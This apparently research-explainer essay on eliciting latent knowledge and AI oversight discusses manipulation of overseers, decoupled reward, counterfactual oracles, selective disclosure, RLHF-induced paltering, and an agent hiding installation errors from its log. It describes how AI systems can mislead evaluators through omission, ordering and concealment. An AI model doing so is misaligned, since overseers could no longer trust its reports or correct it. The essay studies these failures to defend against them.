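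Averaging can also discount good influences. Perhaps one book in 1,000 contains a sound argument against something the viewer does every day, and only the future self who reads it stops doing it. Averaging discounts that change of mind just as it discounts the conversion to paperclips. The viewer can reduce the problem by deciding today to trust future selves who have read widely and heard objections, since futures without that reading then look worse. This favours habits of thought that the viewer already respects, but it cannot distinguish in advance between surprising conclusions that come from good arguments and those that come from tricks.

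An outside marketer makes the problem harder because the AI has to consider the marketer's other options as well as its own to average over what the marketer might have done. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI as sophisticated as the marketer can work out that most of those options would not have led to a love of paperclips. An AI that never considers the possibility of a marketer cannot defend people against one.

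They think the most likely case is in between, where the AI can reason in general terms that someone is probably optimizing against the viewer but cannot reconstruct the particular advertisements the marketer considered. They hope the general reasoning it uses to predict the effect of the marketer's efforts will also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise, but they call this plausible but far from certain.

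Saying what could have been different is easy when the AI is choosing between its own actions, because it has already predicted the result of each, but much harder when the choice belongs to another agent or to a future copy of the AI. Christiano and colleagues say it is fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. This seems to me the weakest part of the proposal, and it is hard to avoid because the most dangerous advertisements are those somebody else has chosen.

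### When most futures go wrong

Christiano and colleagues themselves raise another difficulty. Humans are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose that slightly different air does no obvious harm but impairs people's reasoning so gradually that an onlooker cannot tell when something went wrong. An AI that considers many possible atmospheres might then find that people stay sane in hardly any of them.

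Suppose 999 of 1,000 atmospheres derail people, and all the derailed people come to approve of the same strange future. That future averages 0.999. The future that people who breathe ordinary air would choose averages 0.001, the same as the paperclip world, so averaging favors the strange future. If people were derailed in 999 different ways, every conclusion would score 0.001 and the average would not favor any of them.

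The arithmetic cannot distinguish the advertisement from ordinary air, because in both cases one unusual condition produces one unusual conclusion. The advertisement is unusual because an adversary picked it, and ordinary air is unusual because human reasoning needs it.

In reply, Christiano and colleagues treat the average as a default that a good enough argument can override. One such argument is that a situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The AI could follow a rule of thumb that people and groups should keep living in familiar conditions where possible, without having to understand why other air drives people mad. In the example, the rule has to give ordinary air more weight than the other 999 atmospheres combined.

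"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects the simpler rule that whatever would have happened anyway is safest, because that default may include an adversary at work. But judging futures by their resemblance to familiar life does not clearly exclude the marketer either. Many people have watched advertisements all their lives, and a careful persuader would presumably make this one look like the rest. A person or an AI still has to judge which unusual futures are sane, and that judgment becomes a new target for manipulation.

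Christiano and colleagues worry less about changes to the air than about the advertisement. No intelligent adversary is choosing the atmosphere, so they expect a slow, conservative approach and fairly unsophisticated reasoning to work well enough at first. The AI could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to let things change slowly. The researchers see this more as a general problem of fast technological change than as an alignment problem. That distinction works for air, but it is less clear for a social environment that changes partly because many parties compete for people's attention.

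### A judge from a different future

The AI may also gain from manipulating people. Christiano and colleagues want it to carry out complex plans that today's user cannot evaluate, such as making money in a competitive economy. The natural way to judge such a plan is to predict how happy future people will be with the result, since they will understand it better. But manipulating those people into being happy with any result may be much easier than earning the money.

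"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes decoupling, which means that the person who evaluates a world is never one of the people in it. A plan gains nothing by making its future population easy to please, because someone from a different possible future scores it. The evaluator never meets that population and instead questions today's AI about what it predicts for them, much as the vault's owner looks at predicted footage and questions the reporter.

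Suppose an honest plan leaves people moderately well off, and they rate their own world 0.7. A flattering plan achieves little but persuades everyone to be delighted, and they rate theirs 0.99. The flattering plan scores higher if each population judges its own world. But someone from the honest world would judge the flattering one by what people there actually have, and rate it 0.2.

This stops a plan from raising its own score, but perhaps not from lowering a rival's. With only these two worlds, the flattering plan could also teach its population to despise ordinary prosperity. They would then rate the honest world 0.1, and the flattering plan would win by 0.2 to 0.1. More judges would weaken this effect. If the judge from the flattering world were joined by 98 people from other, untampered worlds who each gave the honest plan 0.7, its average would be about 0.69.

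In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues call their proposal a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which they credit to Tom Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already defined the idea and proved when it works in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and the agent learns how good a situation is only by being in it. In one of their examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The sensor reports maximum reward there, and no evidence from elsewhere contradicts it.

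In decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s* receives a report about the reward of a state *s*′, which may be a different state, so it can check reports from different states against one another. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states whose rewards are either 0 or 1, and an agent that knows reports are corrupt in at most one of the states. In both states, the agent receives the same report, that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent receives a report only about the state it is in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It can rule out one of the four possible combinations of rewards but cannot tell which of the other three is correct.

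Their general result assumes that reports go wrong in at most *q* states. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can get a report on it from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states, where a majority vote must be right. For example, if up to three states may be corrupt, reports from seven are enough, because at least four will be correct and outvote the rest.

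Human judges fit these conditions badly. The proof requires every honest report to agree, but honest people from different futures may disagree about what makes a good life. Christiano and colleagues list this as a serious complication, because the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she evaluates. It is also unclear who could estimate *q* when one argument might persuade many judges. Everitt and colleagues say their assumption is natural for faulty sensors, where corruption depends on where the agent is, but that misjudgments by a human supervisor probably need a different analysis. They also show that without some limit on corruption, no agent can distinguish a world in which every report is true from one in which every report is false in a consistent way.

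A milder form of decoupling keeps the judge in the future that the agent's actions affect. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the agent takes one action but receives feedback about another, which the algorithm samples independently. If the action it takes influences the judge, her ratings may get worse in general, but they will not specifically favour that action. She still gives feedback on situations the agent actually meets, which should make learning more efficient. But the agent can still influence her, whereas a judge in another possible future is out of reach of the plan she evaluates, at least if the AI describes that plan to her honestly.

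### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

A design by Stuart Armstrong approaches the same problem by focusing on the AI's answers. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but it can still influence whoever reads the answers. For instance, an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may prefer a prediction that comes true because people believe it.

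*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens instead. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the actual outcome, then rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

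Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and *E* the erasure. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a score that is highest on average when the oracle states its true expectation. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one. The oracle does best by answering *o* = 𝔼(F | E), its expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that changes its readers earns nothing, because the only answers that count have no readers.

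Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 and a public prediction of 6 therefore made 7.8. For that company, only a prediction of 10.5 would come true if published, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy in public would have been pushed towards it. The counterfactual oracle learned only from cases in which its prediction was erased before anyone saw it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its public predictions still had an error, because they were forecasts of what profits would be if nobody saw them.

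People sometimes want that remaining error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a warning about a future risk should ideally make itself false. The paper also offers a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the imagined world that the system uses to choose its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) includes a diagram of the original design that shows the actual world beside the counterfactual one. No path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world through its readers.

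The counterfactual oracle and ARC's decoupling both prevent a system from scoring better by influencing people. People may still be influenced, since an honest forecast may change its reader's life, as may an advertisement chosen at random. Both proposals assume that harmful influence is rare unless something selects for it.

The oracle and ARC's approach differ in what does the scoring. The oracle needs a question that a machine can settle later, such as a company's profit. To ask it whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to actually test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. No machine can settle whether a future is good, so ARC needs a human judge, and must then decide who she is and what may already have influenced her.

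The oracle's safety can also fail through repetition. If an erasure leads people to put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer, the first may no longer be predicting a world without an oracle's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke find a similar weakness in another of their designs, which only allows answers short enough to be harmless. Suppose five bits are safe, and people split a ten-bit answer between two oracles. If nobody can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the oracles might produce a harmful message that neither could have sent alone. Something like this could happen in the chain of delegation, where the user approves one day at a time and each day looks harmless.

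### Whether the narrow version is enough

In his 2022 post *Is ELK enough?*, based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, Adam Shimi doubts that solving ELK is enough even to protect the diamond. In the post's "lazy" predictor case, the owner can at least ask whether anything has tampered with the sensors.

The post then describes a plan that builds a second AI, smarter than the predictor. The predictor can predict that the footage will look normal but not what this AI will do, much as a weak chess player can predict losing to a champion but not the champion's moves. So it may be unable to answer whether tampering will occur, and the owner has to ask instead whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper. Each fix requires a less direct question, and she may not think of the next one.

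In the comments, a critic replied that ELK is meant to elicit only what the AI knows, and that an AI cannot use what it doesn't know to betray anyone. Shimi answered that the planner may know things that the predictor does not. The critic preferred a design in which planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, so that the reporter can access whatever the planner knows. Shimi agreed that his examples would not really apply to that design, and concluded that the post shows a difficulty for ELK only when the reporter has no access to the planner.

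That resolves much of the problem for the vault but much less of it for the advertisement. Its planner is a marketer who works for someone else, and no reporter shares the marketer's computation. The viewer's AI has to infer from outside what the marketer is doing, so it must again rely on doubtful counterfactuals.

The writer Wei Dai has often raised a different objection. People's views develop through social processes that involve competition between people, which makes it hard to separate the social influence they want from manipulation carried out with the help of AI advisers. In an online discussion of how to protect people while they deliberate, one participant suggested a whitelist of influences that people would choose in advance, but cited Dai's point as a reason this might be difficult. If Dai is right, the averaging argument's starting assumption that manipulation is rare by default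 holds only where few people are trying to persuade. In politics or commerce, someone may have chosen a large share of the possible messages for their effect.

Christiano and colleagues still have a good reason to start with the narrow version of the problem. The methods they examined fail on unambiguous questions about diamonds and living people, and a method that cannot answer those is unlikely to answer questions about manipulation. Even an ambitious solution would need to get these plain facts right first. This justifies working on the narrow version first, but it does not show that a narrow solution would be safe by itself.

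Later replies to critics keep to the narrow aim and are cautious about how far it reaches. One says that ELK never tries to answer questions like "how good is this outcome?", refers readers to the appendices on narrow elicitation and subtle manipulation, and grants that reasonable objections to both remain. In another, written on ARC's behalf, the writer expects a person's judgment to guide deliberation only over the very short term, and would not necessarily be able to tell, watching someone in 2030, whether things were going well for them. That reply counts normal food, normal air and people living their lives as usual as ordinary inputs, and for most people usual life would include a fair amount of advertising.

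## A truthful report that leaves things out

The paperclip advertisement changes what a person wants. Selective reporting can lead the vault's owner to a wrong verdict without changing what she wants, even if every sentence she reads is true. Knowing that someone chose which facts to report protects her only in some cases, which economists have identified fairly precisely.

### An inspection that finds four faults in seven

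*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, and the law then requires him to report the full result.

In the vault, the system takes the prosecutor's place and wants approval for its plans. Suppose that 30% of the plans are safe, and that the owner approves any plan she is at least 50% confident in. An unsafe plan has one of seven equally common faults, and the system proposes an inspection that can find only four of them. Every safe plan passes, and so do three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 plans, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass, and 40 unsafe ones fail. After a pass, the owner's confidence is

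0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

She therefore approves 60 plans, half of which are unsafe. She would approve none without an inspection, and 30 if the inspection found all seven faults.

The owner is rational and knows exactly how the inspection works. She also knows that the system chose it to win as many approvals as possible. A report of "pass" is true, because it means only that the plan passed this inspection. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she approves when she is exactly undecided, but the result barely changes without that assumption. If the inspection passed 42% of unsafe plans instead of three in seven, her confidence after a pass would be 50.5% and she would approve 59.4% of plans.

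The inspection doesn't help her, at least if she minds both kinds of mistake equally. She would be right about 70 plans in 100 if she rejected them all. With the inspection, she is right about the 40 she rejects and 30 of the 60 she approves, which is also 70.

No truthful report could get more than 60% of plans approved. By Bayes' rule, her confidence, averaged over all the reports she might receive, must equal the 30% she started with. She approves a plan only when she is at least 50% confident, so she can approve at most 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% of plans. If she required 90% confidence, the maximum would fall to 33%, and only one in ten approved plans would be unsafe. A stricter threshold is good protection here, but it would also make her reject many safe plans whenever the best available inspection was noisy.

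The system gains by leaving things out because the owner's verdict jumps from "reject" to "approve" at a single level of confidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the sender if the sender's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, one that curves upwards. Suppose the owner approved plans by lottery, with a probability equal to the square of her confidence that the plan was safe. The four-fault inspection would then win approval for 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of plans, and the complete one for 30%. The system would choose the complete inspection, which leaves her certain either way, so the lottery would never reject a safe plan. But she would have to be committed to following the lottery even when it meant a 19% chance of rejecting a plan she was 90% sure was safe.

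All this assumes the owner knows a lot. In a LessWrong thread also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist new to AI alignment connected the paper's model with worries about persuasive AI. One objection in the thread was that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. An owner who can't list the faults can't work out how confident a pass should make her. If she wrongly thinks the inspection finds six faults in seven, she will be 75% confident after a pass when she should be 50% confident.

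The example also raises a problem for ELK. The prosecutor does not know whether the defendant is guilty when he designs the investigation, and afterwards he knows only what he reports. A system that never looks for three of the faults may likewise have no hidden belief about them, so an honest reporter would say "50%". The owner would have to ask about the inspection itself, for example "Which faults would this miss?" If the predictor does foresee the fault, the owner is much better off, because a direct translator can tell her that the diamond will be gone.

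### When silence counts against the sender

Other results from economics are much more encouraging. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but may leave the label blank. A buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. A seller with a one-ounce diamond may truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, but buyers will pay for only half an ounce. Since buyers assume the worst consistent with the label, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

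*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals data only if the buyer's estimate will be at least as high as it would be with the full data. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. A buyer who understands the salesman's habits is also right on average, so the estimate cannot be too high either.

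If this applied to the vault, an owner who received 19 results from a standard list of 20 checks could assume that the missing check had failed. Whether it applies depends on several conditions, and her situation meets some of them better than others.

Claims must be true and easy to verify. If nobody has tampered with what the owner sees, she can check a log entry against the door it describes and look to see where the diamond is. Grossman's buyer verifies after the sale and can return an underweight diamond under a warranty. The owner has no such remedy for a theft, so she needs to verify claims before she approves the plan.

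The facts must also be easy to communicate. Grossman notes that a doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is quicker to say but too vague to verify. The owner is in the patient's position because ELK starts with plans she cannot understand.

The hardest condition to meet is that the owner must know what the system knows. In the strong form of Milgrom's result, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody can currently verify this for an AI system, and ELK would hardly be needed if they could. Suppose that 90 plans in 100 are safe, and that the system has examined half of the safe plans and half of the unsafe ones. It reports "safe" when it has found a plan to be safe and otherwise says nothing. It therefore says nothing about 45 safe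 plans and 10 unsafe ones, so the owner is 82% confident that any one of these plans is safe. That is enough for her to approve all 100 plans, including five that the system knew were unsafe.

An owner who could force the system to disclose everything it knows would still have to control which tests it runs. A review by Kamenica (2019) describes a sender who publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides how much of it to reveal in verifiable messages. The outcomes are the same as for a sender who can commit in advance to any reporting rule. So the four-fault inspection can recur even when the system never gains by withholding what it found.

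We also don't know how committed an AI system is to a reporting rule. Slides by Frechette (2017) describe an experiment that varies the sender's commitment. The sender chooses a rule, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour of a ball and may secretly revise the rule. The message follows the original rule with probability ρ and the revised one otherwise. A fixed model resembles a sender with a high ρ, since people can run it on many test cases and learn its habits. If it behaves differently when it recognizes a test, ρ is lower than they think.

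Finally, the receiver has to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told. An overseer may get very little such feedback, because a fact the system left out of a report may never come to light.

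In an earlier version of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that receivers drew better conclusions when they could see how often senders disclosed at each level of quality. The owner could keep a similar record of which checks the system mentioned for plans that later turned out well or badly, though it would help only with the failures she eventually discovered.

### Five entries out of a hundred

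A system can disclose everything and still control what the owner learns, if she doesn't have time to read it all. Suppose that a log has 100 entries, of which 10 are adverse, and she reads five. If she picks them at random, the chance that she sees at least one adverse entry is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 42%.

If the system orders the list and she reads from the top, she could read 90 entries before reaching an adverse one. A random sample of 25 entries would give her about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

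Milgrom also analyses this case, in which the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the *k* most favourable. The buyer knows this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. So she isn't deceived, but she learns less than she could.

By choosing which log entries the owner sees, the system can remove almost all the information she would get from them. Suppose one plan has 10 adverse entries and another has 60. The system can put five clean entries at the top for either plan, so she can't use them to tell which plan she has. If she drew five entries at random, five clean ones would be strong evidence for the better plan, because she would see that result 58% of the time with the better plan and only 0.9% of the time with the worse one.

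If only one entry is adverse and it is decisive, a random sample of five will find it 5% of the time. The system can also pad the log with harmless entries, all of which could be true. Adding 900 would cut her chance of seeing at least one of the 10 adverse entries from 42% to about 5%. Sampling also can't recover an entry that never reached the log, as when a system hides the error messages from an installation.

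### True statements from language models

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that training can make language models mislead people with true statements. They call this paltering. In one of their examples, an assistant says that a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out the high risks.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Their Marketplace dataset has 1,200 shopping scenarios in which the assistant sees some or all of the products' features but the customer sees only the prices. A language model, o3-mini, judged whether each answer contained paltering. After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8%, while more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating. On BullshitEval, a broader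 set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistant roles, paltering rose by only about 7.9%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Paltering also became more harmful to customers. Liang and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how much each type of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their decisions, with the other types held fixed. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 before RLHF to −0.89 after it, making it the most harmful of the four types after training. The coefficient for unverified claims barely changed, from −0.58 to −0.53. These are correlations, though, and a model may palter most when no product suits the customer, which would make paltering look worse than it is.

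RLHF also produced many plain falsehoods. When the product data showed that a feature was missing, the assistant claimed in 67.9% of cases that it was present, up from 11.8% before RLHF. A rule against false statements would catch those claims but not the paltering.

I would treat the labels with some caution, because people agreed only slightly better than chance about what counted as misleading language (Krippendorff's α was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. The two models are also small and old. The direction of the result seems fairly credible to me, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

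GPT-4o-mini paltered 9.7% more when prompted to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, and 11.5% more when asked to reason before answering.

For ELK, an interesting detail is what happened to the models' beliefs. Liang and colleagues estimated these from the probabilities the models gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that RLHF had not so much confused the model about the truth as made it less committed to reporting it. That suggests there was still knowledge to elicit. Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely claims follow beliefs:

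BI = 1 − |r(*p*, *y*)|,

where *p* is the probability the model privately gives to a statement, *y* is 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false, and *r* is the correlation between them. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. But it can't register an omission. An assistant that claims only what it believes can score close to 0 however much it leaves out, and detectors that look for false statements have the same weakness.

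*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the presentation of a claim matters. In the experiment, 304 people rated their belief in factual claims and opinions on a 100-point slider before and after reading an AI answer. The answers were either sparse or detailed, and their tone showed low, medium or high confidence. Detailed answers had at least two citations, two key facts and two statistics.

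Detailed answers moved beliefs an estimated 3.72 points further towards the AI's position and made people more likely to change sides. A medium-confidence tone shifted beliefs the most, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for high confidence and 10.6 for low.

Wu and colleagues did not test omission, and their factual answers were always correct. Their opinion task comes closer to selective reporting, because the AI argued for one side, which was the participant's half the time and the opposite side the other half. Agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, although the experimenters had assigned its side without regard to which was right. A system that gives an overseer three statistics in favour of a plan and none against it could presumably increase the overseer's agreement in the same way.

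### Asking for the fact that would change the verdict

An honest reporter answers the questions it is asked. If the owner asks whether anyone opened the vault last night, it will tell her, no matter how the system arranged the log. Selective reporting is still a problem for questions she doesn't think to ask. To cover those, she might ask, "Is there a fact that would change my verdict?"

A human simulator would be useless here. It reports what the overseer would believe, and if she knew of a fact that would change her mind, she would already have changed it, so the simulator answers "No". A direct translator could do better, but the question is probably not narrow.

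Whether the overseer would reject the plan after reading one particular sentence has a definite answer, and a predictor that models people well might forecast it. But the answer can depend on the wording, on what she read just before and on how tired she is. The question also asks about every true fact that could change her verdict. If 10,000 facts each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of changing it, the chance that at least one would do so is above 99.99%. The honest answer would nearly always be "Yes", for good plans as well as bad ones. Some of those facts would mislead her. For example, she might reject a sound plan on hearing that the camera's manufacturer had recalled 2,000 cameras, if nobody added that hers was a different model.

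She could ask instead whether she would still approve if she knew and understood everything the system knows. That rules out the misleading half-truths, but the question is about a person who has never existed and whose values might have changed while she learned it all. It looks like a question for ambitious elicitation. Or she could ask whether any fact makes it likely that the diamond will be gone. That question is narrow, but it adds nothing to asking whether the diamond will be gone. The general question is most useful between these extremes, when it draws her attention to something she can then check with plain questions.

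The reporter's answer can also persuade the owner. Suppose she is 90% confident that a plan is safe, and hundreds of facts have some weak bearing on whether it is. The reporter names five, each of which is twice as likely to be true of an unsafe plan as of a safe one. If she treats them as independent evidence, her odds fall from 9:1 to 9:32, and her confidence to 22%. Five equally strong true facts that point the other way would instead raise it to 99.7%. To discount the chosen facts properly, she would need to know how many such facts a typical safe plan has.

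The idea of a direct translator doesn't determine which five facts it should name. Training can penalize the wrong answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", but a request for relevant facts has thousands of correct answers. If people reward the answers that seem most important to them, training may favour the most persuasive facts, and the reporter could become selective without ever saying anything false.

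The owner can limit this by writing her questions before she sees the plan and asking the same ones about every plan. The reporter must answer each one, so she would notice if it skipped any. She can also draw her own random sample from the log. This comes reasonably close to the conditions under which withholding counts against the sender. Her list will still have gaps, so she can ask the general question last to look for them. If the reporter then mentions a loose hinge, she can add hinges to the list and check how many of the plans she has already approved have the same problem.

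## An installation log with the errors hidden

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an agent that installs software on a user's computer. The user judges the agent's work from a log alone, and the agent can keep error messages out of the log by sending them to /dev/null, which discards them. They ask what an agent learns from such judgments, and whether a training algorithm could infer what the user wants if it had an accurate model of the user's beliefs.

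### What the log leads the user to believe

In a simple form of RLHF, the user sees records of two runs and picks the one she prefers. An algorithm infers from many such choices how much she values each run, and the agent then trains to maximize that inferred value. Let *s* be the full history of a run, including whatever happened in the background, and let G(*s*) be its return, or total value to the user. If she saw all of *s*, enough comparisons would reveal G up to a constant, and a constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

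She sees only the log, O(*s*). Her belief B(*s*′ | *o*) is the probability she gives to each possible history *s*′ after reading log *o*. The return she expects is therefore

G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | O(*s*)) × G(*s*′),

summed over all the histories *s*′. Lang and colleagues assume that she tends to pick the log with the higher expected return, and does so more reliably the larger the difference. A standard algorithm takes her choices to be about the histories themselves, so it learns G_obs where it should have learned G.

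A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Averaged over the runs a policy produces, G gives its true value, J, and G_obs gives its perceived value, J_obs. Training on the user's choices favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues measure her mistakes with two errors:

- the overestimation error, E⁺(*s*) = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*));
- the underestimation error, E⁻(*s*) = max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*)).

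At most one of them is above zero for any given history. Their averages over a policy's runs, E⁺ and E⁻, account for the whole difference between how well the policy appears to do (J_obs) and how well it actually does (J): J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

### An installation that works 60% of the time

Suppose an installation succeeds 60% of the time, and a success is worth 1 and a failure −1. With full logging, the log shows either a confirmation or an error, so the user always knows what happened. The true and perceived values are both 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

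The agent could instead suppress every message about the installation, so that the log is clean whether or not the installation succeeds. If the user takes a clean log to mean a 90% chance of success, she expects a return of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the true expected return is still 0.2. She overestimates the return by 1.8 in the 40% of runs that fail, which contributes 0.72 on average, and underestimates it by 0.2 in the 60% that succeed, which contributes 0.12. The difference between these contributions is 0.6, which is the gap between 0.8 and 0.2.

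Training picks this up from her choices between two failed runs. If she saw everything, she would be indifferent between a failure with the error shown and one with the error hidden. Judging by the logs, she rates the first at −1 and the second at 0.8. Under Lang and colleagues' formula, with the sensitivity parameter set to 1, she picks the hidden failure 86% of the time.

The agent gains from hiding the errors only because the user is too optimistic. If she thought a clean log meant a 60% chance of success, hiding the errors would look worth 0.2 to her, the same as showing them. Lang and colleagues note that perceived and true value are equal if the user knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call that case unrealistic.

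So far, hiding the errors doesn't make her worse off, since both policies are truly worth 0.2. But she may well mind a hidden failure more than a visible one, for instance because she then relies on software that isn't installed. If a hidden failure is worth −1.5, the true value of hiding errors falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. A clean log still looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75 to her, so training would still favour the agent that hides its errors.

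### Looking better than it is, or paying to look good

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy. The policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and perceived value are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and true value are both lower, which means that it gives the user a fairer impression of its work, but the effort of doing so makes the overall result worse. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a one-hour meeting going through last week's work when 15 minutes would do, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

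Their theorem assumes that the same state of the world always produces the same observation, that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons, and that the user chooses in the way described above. Under these assumptions, a policy that is best by perceived value but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by true value but not by perceived value.

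This follows from the identity J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. The first policy has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that either its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem is therefore closer to a classification than to a prediction. It gives no estimate of how often the best-looking policy will be a bad one, or how bad it will be. It also does not cover the version of the example in which hiding errors carries no penalty, because neither policy there is truly worse, although hiding them still meets the definition of deceptive inflation. That definition does not require the agent to intend anything or to have any model of the user.

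Lang and colleagues' own version of the installation shows both failures. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. Hiding a failure carries a further penalty, set to 1 here. A successful installation always leaves a confirmation in the log. If the log shows only the drivers, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Their formulas give these values.

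| After installing the drivers | True value (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Perceived value | True value (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicion" is the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and show any errors, but hiding them looks better. A visible failure is certain to lower the agent's score by 5, so hiding errors scores higher unless the user is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure.

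In the second case she is that suspicious. The installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, which she reads as a likely cover-up, so the agent looks better to her if it attempts the installation and lets her see it fail. This is overjustification, and it leaves her 3.5 worse off. Suspicion of silence protects the buyer in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, but here the agent has no easy way to show that it did nothing.

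In a second example, the agent's behavior depends on how the user interprets a silent log. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation prints nothing by default, but the agent can instead print a long, detailed log that the user would rather not see. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but training never selects it. If the user sees a silent log and believes there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy was installed quietly, the agent skips NumPy and lets her assume that it is there. Below 30%, the agent prints the long log to prove that it did the work.

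Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training agents on the choices of a simulated user. The results matched the theory exactly for CUDA, and in all but four of the settings they tried for NumPy. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real users read logs.

### Correcting for what the user believed

If the algorithm knew what the user believed when she read each log, it could credit her rating to the history she had in mind. Suppose it has learned that she values a confirmation at 1, an error at −1 and a clean log at 0.75, and that it knows she takes a clean log to mean a 90% chance of success. Then

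0.9 × (quiet success) + 0.1 × (hidden failure) = 0.75.

If a success is worth 1 whether or not the log mentions it, a hidden failure must be worth −1.5. This is correct, even though she never knew she was looking at a hidden failure. The algorithm can then use the real success rate of 60% to calculate that hiding errors is worth 0 and full logging is worth 0.2, and train the agent to show its errors.

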